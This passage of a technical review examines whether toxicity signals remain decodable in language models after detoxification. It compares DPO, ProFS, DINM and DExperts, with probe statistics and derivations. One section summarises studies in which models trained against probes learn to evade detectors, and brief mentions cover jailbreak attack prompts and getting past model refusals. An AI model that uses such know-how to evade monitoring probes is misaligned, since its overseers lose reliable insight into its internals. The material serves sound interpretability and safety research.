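With 100 replies, the classifier version's true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.94, a range that includes the one-probe result. The classifier and ten-probe versions differ by about 2.5 standard errors, which is probably more than sampling error, although the approximation is rough for AUCs near 1. With 1,000 replies, all three gaps would be far too large to be sampling error. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, and each version ran only once.

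*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses a more careful procedure, though on models that fine-tuning had made harmful. It splits the data into five parts, fits a new probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. It reports the spread of the harmfulness probe's AUC across the five tests and leaves out any layer with fewer than five examples of either class per part. A sample of 11 toxic replies would not meet that minimum, since each part would contain only two or three.

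The retrained probes also had few toxic replies to train on. Of the 500 replies used to train each probe, about 55 were toxic for the classifier version and 75 for the ten-probe version, compared with about 115 for the original model. Each probe's direction has more than a thousand components to fit. This probably helps explain why retrained probes did worse than held-out ones in the classifier version. It doesn't explain why the held-out probes also did worst there, because the team had trained them on the original model, where toxic replies were more common.

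Milder toxicity could lower both scores. The classifier version trained the model away from the replies Detoxify scores as most toxic, and Detoxify also labelled the test replies. Many of the replies still labelled toxic may therefore have scored just above the cut-off of 0.5. Any probe would struggle to rank toxic replies that score around 0.55 above harmless ones that score around 0.45, even if the hidden states represent toxicity as well as before. The probe versions may have left more blatant insults, which are easier to detect.

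Under this explanation, training on a probe's choices should also leave behind the toxic replies that the probe misses, so the training probes' AUC should fall. It stayed at 0.977 and 0.987, which weakens the explanation. The three versions show at most that a toxicity rate does not determine how well a probe will work afterwards. It remains unclear whether the ranker changed the hidden states or only the mix of replies, because every model was probed on its own text.

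### Why equally good probes point in different directions

The average cosine similarity between the ten probes is 0.25, and individual pairs range from about 0.17 to 0.33, so outliers don't explain the average. Probes this different can work equally well when numbers in the hidden state are correlated. Suppose that two numbers always rise and fall together. A probe that uses only the first gives every text the same score as a probe that uses only the second, yet their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0. Real hidden states contain many correlated numbers, and random variation in a sample of 500 texts determines how a probe spreads its weight among them.

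Wehner and Fritz also suggest that the probes settled in different local minima. That is unlikely, because logistic regression with their penalty has only one minimum for each training set. Unless the fitting stopped early, the differences come from the samples.

A similarity of 0.25 is still far above chance. Two random directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. So the probes do share something. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own, an average similarity of 0.25 means that the shared part makes up a quarter of the squared length. The cosine similarity between a single probe and the shared direction is then $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. For the average of ten probes it is

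$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75/10}} \approx 0.88$$

because averaging cancels most of the independent parts. The figure is only a guide, since the team averaged the probes' probabilities rather than their directions. But it suggests why ten probes might rank replies more as a held-out probe would, and so why the held-out AUC was 0.994 with ten probes and 0.938 with one.

Comparing the directions of an old and a new probe is a poor way to find out whether detoxification has moved the toxicity signal, because two probes on the same unchanged model can be 75 degrees apart.

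### Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments

The same study includes an experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given texts. Here the texts were 10,000 toxic comments, so the training made the model more toxic. Its toxicity rate rose from 0.22 to 0.38. The team wanted to know whether a probe could limit such a rise when developers train on unfiltered text, for example from social media. They added the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

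$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(\bar h)$$

The probe stayed frozen, but its score now directly affected the model's weights, unlike in the DPO versions. With $\lambda = 1$, the toxicity rate was 0.35 both with one probe and when cycling through ten, or three fewer toxic replies per 100 than without the penalty. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, the rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, and making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger did not consistently lower them.

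| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

None of these models is detoxified, so their high AUCs are not evidence that toxicity stays decodable after detoxification, but they do help check the DPO results. These models write about three times as many toxic replies as the classifier version did, and their AUCs are all similar. This is consistent with the suspicion that the classifier version's AUC was only 0.770 partly because its toxic replies were scarce or mild.

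The accuracy of the probe used as a penalty fell from 0.974 to 0.942, which Wehner and Fritz interpret as partial evasion. A test on 100 replies would have a standard error of about 0.02 at this accuracy, so the drop may be noise. If the drop is real, the evasion was shallow, since new probes on the same model reached 0.973.

### Can training against a probe hide the signal?

The wider worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. If training rewards a low probe score, the model could learn to write abuse with hidden states that the probe doesn't recognize, and the toxicity signal would seem to disappear.

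Whether a model learns to evade a detector depends on how the detector is used in training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label preferred and rejected replies. With reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new replies and learns from their rewards, a weak detector produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. A more accurate detector or a stronger penalty for drifting from an honest reference model produced honest models. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration, because DPO learns from fixed pairs of replies and gets no feedback on which new replies would get past the detector.

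This makes the high training-probe AUCs of Wehner and Fritz less surprising, since their DPO versions also learned from fixed pairs. The comparison is limited, though, because Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, even when it scored replies from the trained model. The evasion they found was therefore in the wording of the replies, and it does not show what had happened inside the trained models.

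In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models both for writing harmful text and for avoiding detection by a probe, then tested the trained models' hidden states. Linear probes that average over tokens, the kind Wehner and Fritz used, often failed, while probes that take the highest token score or learn which tokens to weight mostly still worked. Models can therefore learn to evade a probe, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary detoxification teaches them to, because a detoxified model gets no reward for writing abuse.

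*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) studies a setting closer to detoxification. It trains two models that comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour and Mistral 7B, to lower a probe's harmfulness score on their own replies. When the probe was frozen, the training loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. The scores of harmful and harmless replies had both dropped below the old threshold, and the two groups remained separable. The paper's plots of these scores give direct evidence of the kind of shift that Wehner and Fritz only suspected.

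When the team kept refitting the probe during training, the models became much less harmful, and the probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees. Every refit used the same labelled texts, so different samples can't account for the turn. New probes on the finished models still reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Each test used 250 harmful and 250 harmless replies, which gives a standard error of about 0.016. The replies came from a fixed dataset, so changes in the models' own writing can't explain these AUCs.

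That makes it better evidence than the toxicity experiments that a linear signal can survive heavy pressure against it. It has three limits as evidence about toxicity:

- The probes detect harmful content such as instructions for making weapons, which differs from insults and slurs.
- Each AUC comes from the best layer, so a loss in other layers would not appear in it.
- The refitted probes covered the probe-trained models, while the DPO models in the same comparison got none.

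Such a probe can also depend on vocabulary. In one example, a trained model was asked about a bomb and described a dessert with that name. A newly fitted probe rated the reply as mostly benign but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested DPO and several other detoxification methods. For their neuron analysis, they took the toxicity direction from the original model and did not refit the probe after detoxification. The analysis shows how far each method changed toxic neurons, but not whether a new probe would find toxicity elsewhere in the hidden states.

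### Why the Llama and Aya results look different

Waldis and colleagues also trained new probes after DPO, and these recovered less about toxicity at every layer of three larger models. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wehner and Fritz | Waldis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23, with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| DPO pairs | About 7,000, from the model's own replies to hostile comments | 24,576, from continuations of Wikipedia sentences |
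| Text the probe reads | The model's replies | Prompts and replies, probed separately |
| Labels | Toxic or harmless, from Detoxify | Scores from 0 to 1, from Perspective |
| Layers | Layer 20 | All layers |
| Measure | AUC | Correlation of predicted with actual scores |

The choice of measure can make the same loss look larger or smaller. Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with equal spread, and that the group averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If a share $p$ of the texts is toxic, then

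$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is the correlation between the probe's score and the toxic-or-harmless label. This gives the following values:

| AUC | Correlation, half of texts toxic | Correlation, 11% of texts toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
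| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.94 looks much less serious than the corresponding fall in correlation, from 0.72 to 0.57 in the last column. Waldis and colleagues correlated predictions with continuous scores, so these figures don't convert their results exactly, but they indicate how far the two measures can diverge. Continuous scores are also harder to predict, because the probe has to distinguish a mild insult from a vicious one, whereas a cut-off at 0.5 treats them as equal.

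Heavier training is the most likely reason for a real difference in the hidden states. The Llama and Aya models were trained for up to 20 passes over more than three times as many pairs as Gemma, and their perplexity rose by 16% to 22%. Gemma's perplexity on held-out toxic comments rose by only about 6%, from 39 to between 41 and 42. The tests used different texts, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest DPO changed Gemma less. Gemma was also trained on text it had generated itself, and shifting the odds between two replies that are already likely under the model may require smaller changes than learning from another model's text.

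Adapters are a less promising explanation, because both groups of models had them instead of full fine-tuning.

Model size doesn't explain much either, at least before detoxification. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, probes on four unmodified models classified 91.0% to 96.1% of Jigsaw's comments correctly. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, reached 95.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.6%. Most of these comments are harmless, so accuracy is a rough measure, but the results give no sign that toxicity is harder to decode from a small model. Neither study tested how size affects the loss during DPO.

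The Llama and Aya results are also modest evidence against the idea that probe-ranked pairs protect the signal. Lee and colleagues had used a probe to steer the rejected continuations in the training pairs towards toxicity, so a probe helped choose what the models learned to avoid, but the signal still weakened. The evidence is only modest because this was a probe of GPT-2, not of the models being trained.

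The remaining conflict between the studies is small for replies. The Gemma version trained on classifier-ranked pairs also lost decodability, and in both studies the detoxified models' replies had changed along with their hidden states. The evidence for a real loss is stronger for prompts, which were identical before and after DPO. Wehner and Fritz excluded prompt tokens from their averages, so Gemma could have lost just as much information about the hostile comments without affecting the AUCs they measured.

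## Weight edits and decoding filters: what they leave inside the model

Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so its effect on the hidden states has to be measured. Other detoxification methods change one chosen part of the system, so much of their effect on the hidden states can be worked out from the architecture. A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ depends only on the text up to that token and on the weights up to layer $\ell$. If a method doesn't change those weights, the same text produces the same hidden state, and every probe on it gives the same score as before.

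*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) changes only the next-token probabilities. ProFS, from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), deletes directions from the feed-forward weights of a model's upper layers. DINM, from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tunes the feed-forward weights of a single layer.

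| Method | What changes | What stays identical on the same text | What a new probe should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Next-token probabilities | Every hidden state | The same AUC at every layer (by construction) |
| ProFS in GPT-2 medium | Value vectors of layers 15 to 24 | Hidden states of layers 1 to 14 | The same AUC up to layer 14 (by construction), some loss above it (inferred) |
| DINM in Mistral-7B | Value vectors of layer 32, the last | Hidden states of layers 1 to 31 | The same AUC up to layer 31 (by construction), unknown at layer 32 |

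Unlike Wehner and Fritz, who trained a new probe after DPO, none of the three studies trained one on a detoxified model. They measured toxicity and perplexity and compared weights, so any prediction about a probe is an inference. Inferences marked "by construction" follow from how a transformer computes and need no experiment.

### Reweighting the next word

DExperts runs three language models side by side: the base model, an expert fine-tuned on harmless comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step it combines their probabilities for every token $w$:

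$$\tilde p(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\left(\frac{p^+(w)}{p^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p$ comes from the base model, $p^+$ from the expert and $p^-$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$. Suppose the base model gives an insult and a neutral word a probability of 0.2 each. If the expert gives the insult 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and the insult's weight falls to 0.002. If both give the neutral word 0.1, its weight stays at 0.2, making it 100 times as likely as the insult.

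On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the method reduced GPT-2 Large's measured toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger GPT-2, rose from 25.5 to 32.4. The expert writing alone still had a toxicity probability of 0.464, so the contrast between the two helper models matters more than the expert's own lower toxicity. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada through an interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens and their log-probabilities. It reduced toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 without access to the model's weights or hidden states.

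Uppaal and colleagues later compared several methods on GPT-2 medium with the challenge prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, toxicity was 48.0 for the original model, 36.3 after DPO, 26.8 after ProFS and 13.9 with DExperts. DExperts produced the least toxic text, but it is the only one of the three methods that leaves all of the base model's hidden states unchanged, so low toxicity in the output is not evidence that anything has been removed from the hidden states.

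DExperts does not change the base model, so a probe of that model gets the same AUC before and after detoxification if it reads the same text. If it reads the system's own replies instead, its AUC could change, because DExperts changes the replies. The complete system probably holds more information about toxicity than the base model alone, because it includes an anti-expert trained on about 160,000 toxic comments.

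A decoding-time method can still change the hidden states. PPLM, for example, adjusts them at every step as the model generates text. The method in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) instead learns to separate toxic from non-toxic text in the model's own representations and uses the result to steer the choice of the next token. It would stop working if toxicity were no longer decodable from those representations.

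### How ProFS finds and deletes toxic directions

ProFS needs pairs of toxic and harmless texts. Uppaal and colleagues drew 500 from the pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for DPO. The edit then takes four steps at each chosen layer:

1. Subtract. Compute one vector for each text, and subtract the harmless text's vector from the toxic one's. The differences form the rows of a matrix $T^0$.
2. Drop the mean direction. Average the harmless vectors to get $\mu$, and remove the part of every difference that lies along $\mu$.
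3. Find the leading directions. A singular value decomposition yields perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the differences lies along each.
4. Project. Remove the first $k$ directions from the matrix $W$ that holds the layer's value vectors.

In symbols:

$$T = T^0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right) = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^\top, \qquad W' = (I - P)\,W$$

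After the edit, no value vector in the layer has any component along $v_1, \dots, v_k$, so the feed-forward block can no longer write in those directions. In GPT-2 medium, $k$ was 2. Projected onto the vocabulary, the first direction promotes swear words, and the second promotes a mix of swear words and words such as "stupid" and "damn". The third and fourth promote words for editorial disclaimers and for politics, so the edit keeps them. ProFS therefore mainly targets explicit vocabulary, and information about threats or polite contempt may lie in directions it does not remove.

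The measured results for GPT-2 medium were as follows:

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO, 500 pairs | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| ProFS, 50 pairs | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs, without step 2 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

The last row shows why the edit must preserve the mean direction, which promotes frequent tokens such as commas, "the" and "and". Without this direction, the model writes nonsense, which a toxicity classifier scores as harmless. The choice of layers also matters, since editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6, while editing layers 15 to 24 gave the 26.8 in the table.

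ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. When the toxic and harmless texts were swapped in half the pairs, toxicity after ProFS was 28.2, whereas DPO trained on the same pairs raised it to 51.4. Swapping a pair flips the sign of its row $t_i$ in $T$. This has almost no effect on ProFS because the decomposition depends only on $T^\top T$, the sum of $t_i t_i^\top$ over the rows, and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$. The edit removes a direction along which toxic and harmless texts differ, regardless of which end is toxic. This is at least the kind of difference a probe needs to detect toxicity.

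### The argument that ProFS is a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues connect the two methods through a simplified model with one weight matrix, in which the probability of token $y$ after a text with vector $x$ is proportional to $\exp(u_y^\top W x)$. The first step of DPO then changes $W$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top - u_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top\right)$$

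where the plus sign marks the harmless member of a pair and the minus sign the toxic one. They assume that each vector is a sum of parts:

$$x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + Bf_i + Cg_i + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Cg_i + \text{noise}$$

The columns of $B$ are toxic directions, and those of $C$ describe the context shared by both texts in a pair. The DPO step multiplies the two texts' vectors by different token vectors before subtracting, so the context does not cancel and the step mixes $B$ with context, the mean $\mu$ and noise. The noise averages out only over many pairs. ProFS subtracts the two vectors directly, which cancels $Cg_i$ exactly, then removes $\mu$ and keeps the strongest remaining directions. On this argument, both methods target the directions in $B$, but ProFS estimates them more cleanly.

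Measurements give the argument some support. The team computed the first DPO gradient for each layer's value vectors and found that the ProFS directions accounted for a much larger share of it than of a random matrix. As the argument predicts, this share grew in later layers and as the number of pairs rose from 8 to 128.

The derivation from the simplified model does not explain the measured overlap. In that model, the toxic directions multiply $W$ from the right, the side applied to the incoming vector. ProFS multiplies $W$ from the left, which changes the block's output, and the gradient measurement also concerns the left side.

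The comparison also covers only the first of thousands of DPO steps. A full DPO run shifts every value vector very slightly and barely changes its direction, whereas ProFS removes a component outright. The loss of decodability that Waldis and colleagues measured after DPO is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ProFS.

### Why a deleted direction can leave toxicity readable

Take four texts whose hidden states have two numbers, and delete one direction from the hidden states themselves:

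| Text | Hidden state | After deleting (1, 0) | After deleting (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic A | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Toxic B | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless D | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

A probe that uses only the first number separates the texts perfectly, scoring the toxic ones 3 and 2 and the harmless ones 0 and 1. After the first deletion, this frozen probe scores every text 0, and its AUC is 0.5. But the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6, so the second number also carries information about toxicity. A probe retrained on the second number scores the toxic texts 1 and 2 and the harmless ones 0 and −1, and its AUC is again 1.

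Deleting (1, 1) instead, the direction between the average toxic and the average harmless text, leaves each group with one text at (1, −1) and one at (0, 0), so no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart. Deleting one direction can therefore remove all of the information that separates the groups or none of it, and only retraining a probe can show which.

*Refit the Probe* tested deletions like the first one in small networks trained to track a running quantity, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After the researchers deleted the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the earlier accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Hidden states in these networks have 128 dimensions, and in most cases a new probe still performed above chance after the researchers had deleted 100 directions. In two pretrained models with 768-dimensional states, deleting 256 directions brought a new probe down to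 chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Toxicity may be stored less redundantly than bracket depth, but two directions out of 1,024 is still a very small deletion by comparison.

An earlier study of toxicity shows how a frozen classifier can mislead. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji deleted seven directions from BERT's sentence vectors, and the accuracy of their linear classifiers fell from 0.77–0.87 to 0.50–0.56. They concluded that almost no toxic representations remained. On Civil Comments, the classifier flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments and 300 of 1,000 harmless ones before the deletion, and none of either afterwards. Accuracy would also be 0.50 if every score had fallen below the threshold but the comments were still ranked in the same order. They did not report an AUC or fit a new classifier, so the result doesn't establish that the information was gone.

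ProFS chooses its directions from differences between paired texts, so it is more like deleting (1, 1) than (1, 0). But step 2 preserves any toxicity information that lies along $\mu$, and ProFS applies the projection to weights, which is much weaker than applying it to hidden states. Suppose the state (3, 1) of text A is the sum of (2, 1) from the embeddings, the attention blocks and the lower layers, and (1, 0) from an edited feed-forward block. Preventing that block from writing along (1, 0) leaves a hidden state of (2, 1). Two thirds of the signal along that direction remains, and even the frozen probe can detect it.

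In GPT-2 medium, the edit skips layers 1 to 14, so what they write to the residual stream is unchanged, and the attention blocks in the upper layers can still copy information from earlier tokens. Each layer also has its own forbidden directions, so one block may write along a direction forbidden to another. A retrained probe would probably have somewhat lower AUC in the upper layers and the same AUC in the lower ones. The size of the upper-layer drop would have to be measured.

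Edited models still seem to process toxic language. A ProFS-edited Mistral-7B answered a question about the origin of a common swear word and explained why slurs can hurt people. These are a few selected examples, so they show only that the edit does not destroy all knowledge of the words.

*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) extends ProFS by combining the candidate directions from all layers into one global set. This closes one of these gaps because the edit then removes the same directions from every edited layer. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) develops the method further and reports results on Qwen3-14B. Deleting more directions lowered toxicity but raised perplexity, and starting the deletion in the earliest layers raised perplexity severely. The added directions evidently carry other information too, so an edit strong enough to make toxicity undecodable might do considerable damage to the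 model unless it separates toxicity from that information better than these projections do.

### DINM: tuning one layer

Wang and colleagues designed DINM to permanently change the toxic value vectors, because DPO had been found to leave them in place. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, covers harmful requests in nine categories, from offensiveness to illegal activity, and wraps each request in one of 48 attack prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. These categories are much broader than toxic text in the sense of insults, slurs and threats.

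DINM needs one example, consisting of an adversarial request, an unsafe reply and a safe one. It first finds the layer at which the two replies have the most different hidden states:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\;\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2$$

DINM then tunes only that layer's value vectors, for ten steps in Mistral-7B. The loss rewards the safe reply and penalizes any change in the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also appends a sentence to every request, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

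For Mistral, the search chose layer 32, the last, on all 1,350 test examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it chose layer 29 on 1,147 of them and layer 30 or 32 on the rest. The formula probably favours late layers because the entries of the residual stream usually grow from layer to layer, and the distance between two states tends to grow with them. This growth has little to do with toxicity, and dividing by the typical size of the hidden states would correct for it. The choice of layer does affect the output, since editing a randomly chosen layer of Mistral instead lowered the average share of safe replies from 96.6% to 67.9%.

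On requests and attack prompts unlike the one used for the edit, the average share of safe replies rose from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral and from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama-2. The appended sentence alone, without any tuning, raised the share to 74.3% in Mistral and 65.3% in Llama-2, about half of the total improvement in each model.

To compare mechanisms, the team trained a toxicity probe on Jigsaw's comments and took two measurements in Mistral. The toxicity of the located weights is the average cosine similarity between the layer's value vectors and the probe's direction. The activation shift is the change in the neuron activations that multiply those vectors, averaged over the 1,350 adversarial requests. The table adds the output results from a separate test that the three methods shared:

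| | Safe replies | Trivia questions answered correctly | Toxicity of the located weights | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 51.2% | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.5% | 10.3% | Almost unchanged | Large |
| DPO | 93.7% | 6.1% | Almost unchanged | Large |
| DINM | 97.1% | 42.9% | 2.72% lower | None |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it, though they call this mechanism hypothetical. A reduction of 2.72% would lower an average similarity of 0.0500 to 0.0486. A change this small is unlikely to explain a rise in safe replies from 48% to 97%. The tuning may have changed the weights in ways that their similarity to a probe does not measure.

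The absence of an activation shift follows from DINM's design. DINM freezes the weights that determine the activations reaching layer 32's value vectors, so those activations cannot change on the same text. The appended sentence doesn't affect activations on the request itself, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

In Mistral, DINM edits layer 32, the last layer, whose output is used only to calculate next-token probabilities. The first 31 layers therefore compute the same hidden states for an insult as before the edit, and a probe on any of them works exactly as well. This makes DINM in Mistral closer to a learned decoding filter than to the removal of toxicity from the model. In Llama-2, DINM usually edits layer 29, so the change can affect three later layers, but the hidden states of layers 1 to 28 are again identical.

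*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) keeps both an original and an edited feed-forward block, and sends each input through one or the other based on the toxicity it detects in the hidden states. The method therefore relies on toxicity remaining decodable at the point where it chooses a block. It aims to avoid the needless refusals and lost knowledge that edits like DINM cause.

### Locating toxicity in layers and heads

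If toxicity had a compact location in the model, deleting it might remove both the toxic behaviour and the decodable signal. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for such a location in five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They compared average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, and separately compared how strongly the two kinds of prompt affected each layer's gradients. The locations differed between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest differences were in the first few feed-forward blocks. The gradient differences were strongest in early layers in TinyLlama and in layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. Attention and feed-forward blocks showed strong differences at similar depths. The study's abstract places toxicity mainly in early feed-forward layers, but its detailed results fit its other conclusion better, that toxicity is dispersed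 and hard to locate.

One of their two interventions scales down the output of the chosen blocks while the model writes. The other is a permanent edit that subtracts a simple matrix from the weights. Let $\mu_T$ be the average activation on toxic prompts and $\delta$ its difference from the average on neutral prompts. For an input $\phi$, the edit changes the block's output to

$$W'\phi = W\phi - \alpha\,\frac{\mu_T\cdot\phi}{\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}\,\delta$$

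Mild weight edits had modest measured effects. With ten edited layers in TinyLlama, the share of replies classified as unsafe by PolyGuard, a safety classifier, fell from 44.6% to 29.8%, and perplexity rose from 17.6 to 19.5. At ten times the strength, the unsafe share in Llama-3.2-3B fell from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297 and the text was incoherent. Results sometimes improved under LlamaGuard, a second classifier, but worsened under PolyGuard.

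Beniwal and Singh judged these interventions by the models' output and did not probe the hidden states afterwards. The formula suggests much of the signal would remain. The edit is meant to leave neutral inputs unchanged, which requires $\mu_T\cdot\phi$ to be near zero for them. But Uppaal and colleagues found that the average toxic and harmless vectors in GPT-2 medium point in almost the same direction. If that also holds here, $\mu_T\cdot\phi$ is similar for both kinds of text, and the edit subtracts nearly the same vector from every output. A constant shift leaves a retrained probe's AUC unchanged at that point in the network, even if it makes toxic words less likely.

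Finding a large difference also does not show where best to intervene. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* examined, the layer where a probe worked best differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm. For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, the probe worked best at layer 11, while deleting its direction did the most harm at layer 7.

Toxic information can also pass through attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, which ProFS and DINM do not edit. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) translates each head's contribution into vocabulary words and counts how many of the top 50 are toxic. It then subtracts a toxic direction from the output of the heads with high counts, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Partial subtraction gave a controllable trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. The direction comes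 from the vectors $u_w$ that turn the final hidden state into word probabilities, so subtracting it removes what directly promotes toxic words. A probe can still detect toxicity if other directions carry the same information, and the unedited heads continue to copy information about an abusive prompt into the hidden states of the reply.

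## Erasing the signal, and whether toxic output returns

The case for erasing the toxicity signal is an argument in four steps:

1. After detoxification, toxicity remains decodable from the hidden states.
2. Whatever makes it decodable can also drive toxic output.
3. A little further training or pressure is enough to bring that output back.
4. A method that erases the signal is therefore safer than one that only changes the output.

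Sepahvand and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimization), which trains a model until toxic and harmless replies have similar hidden states. The evidence for the first step is mixed, since new probes worked well on some detoxified models and noticeably worse on others. The other steps need separate evidence, because a probe only reads hidden states and doesn't test how they affect the model's output.

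### Information that remains and information that acts

Even a strong toxicity signal is weak evidence that a model has kept a toxic capability. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested image classifiers after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular data or abilities from a finished model. Accuracy on the "forgotten" classes fell to almost zero, but new linear probes on the classifiers' features could still identify them. Probes also did fairly well on a model never trained on those classes, because features learned from other images could tell them apart. A language model trained only on polite text would probably also have hidden states that separate insults from compliments. A probe's score on such a model would be a better baseline than an AUC of 0.5.

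There is firmer evidence that the ability to produce toxic text can survive training. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity after DPO by changing a few weights. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it caused misaligned answers in the original model, and weakening it suppressed them in versions that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The study measured misaligned answers in general, not insults or slurs. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to find the neurons involved, which ties their result to the direction a probe detects. The OpenAI team found its feature with a sparse autoencoder, so it may differ from what a toxicity probe detects.

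Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to connect decodable information with behaviour using questions that instruction-tuned models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They got past each model's refusals to obtain its numerical answers. They then used a linear probe to predict those answers from the last token's hidden state when the model read a neutral sentence naming the occupation. For Gemma-2-9B, most correlations were around 0.7. Probes fitted on a base model sometimes predicted the aligned version's answers about as well as probes fitted on the aligned version itself. These base-model probes transferred well for countries but often badly for political figures and invented names.

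The researchers then asked the aligned models to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations, the probe's values correlated with this ranking at more than 0.7. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information. But the comparisons concern the same attribute that the probe decodes, the researchers had to get past a refusal to obtain them, and each reported correlation is the highest across all layers. The same result would appear if the probe's values and the model's choices both came from some other internal source. Only removing the decoded information and repeating the comparisons could rule that out.

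The transfer result raises the possibility that fine-tuning suppresses toxic output while leaving the base model's linear representation of toxicity in place. The link to later choices applies less well to toxicity. A model has little legitimate use for an IQ estimate it associates with an occupation's name, but a detoxified model may need its toxicity signal to answer an insult politely. Relying on that signal could therefore be a sign of safe behaviour.

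### How little training brings toxicity back

Toxicity can return without any toxic training data. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used a hate speech classifier to score one continuation for each of 2,400 prompts. They chose 1,000 of the prompts for severe toxicity, so the toxicity rates are higher than in everyday use.

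| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
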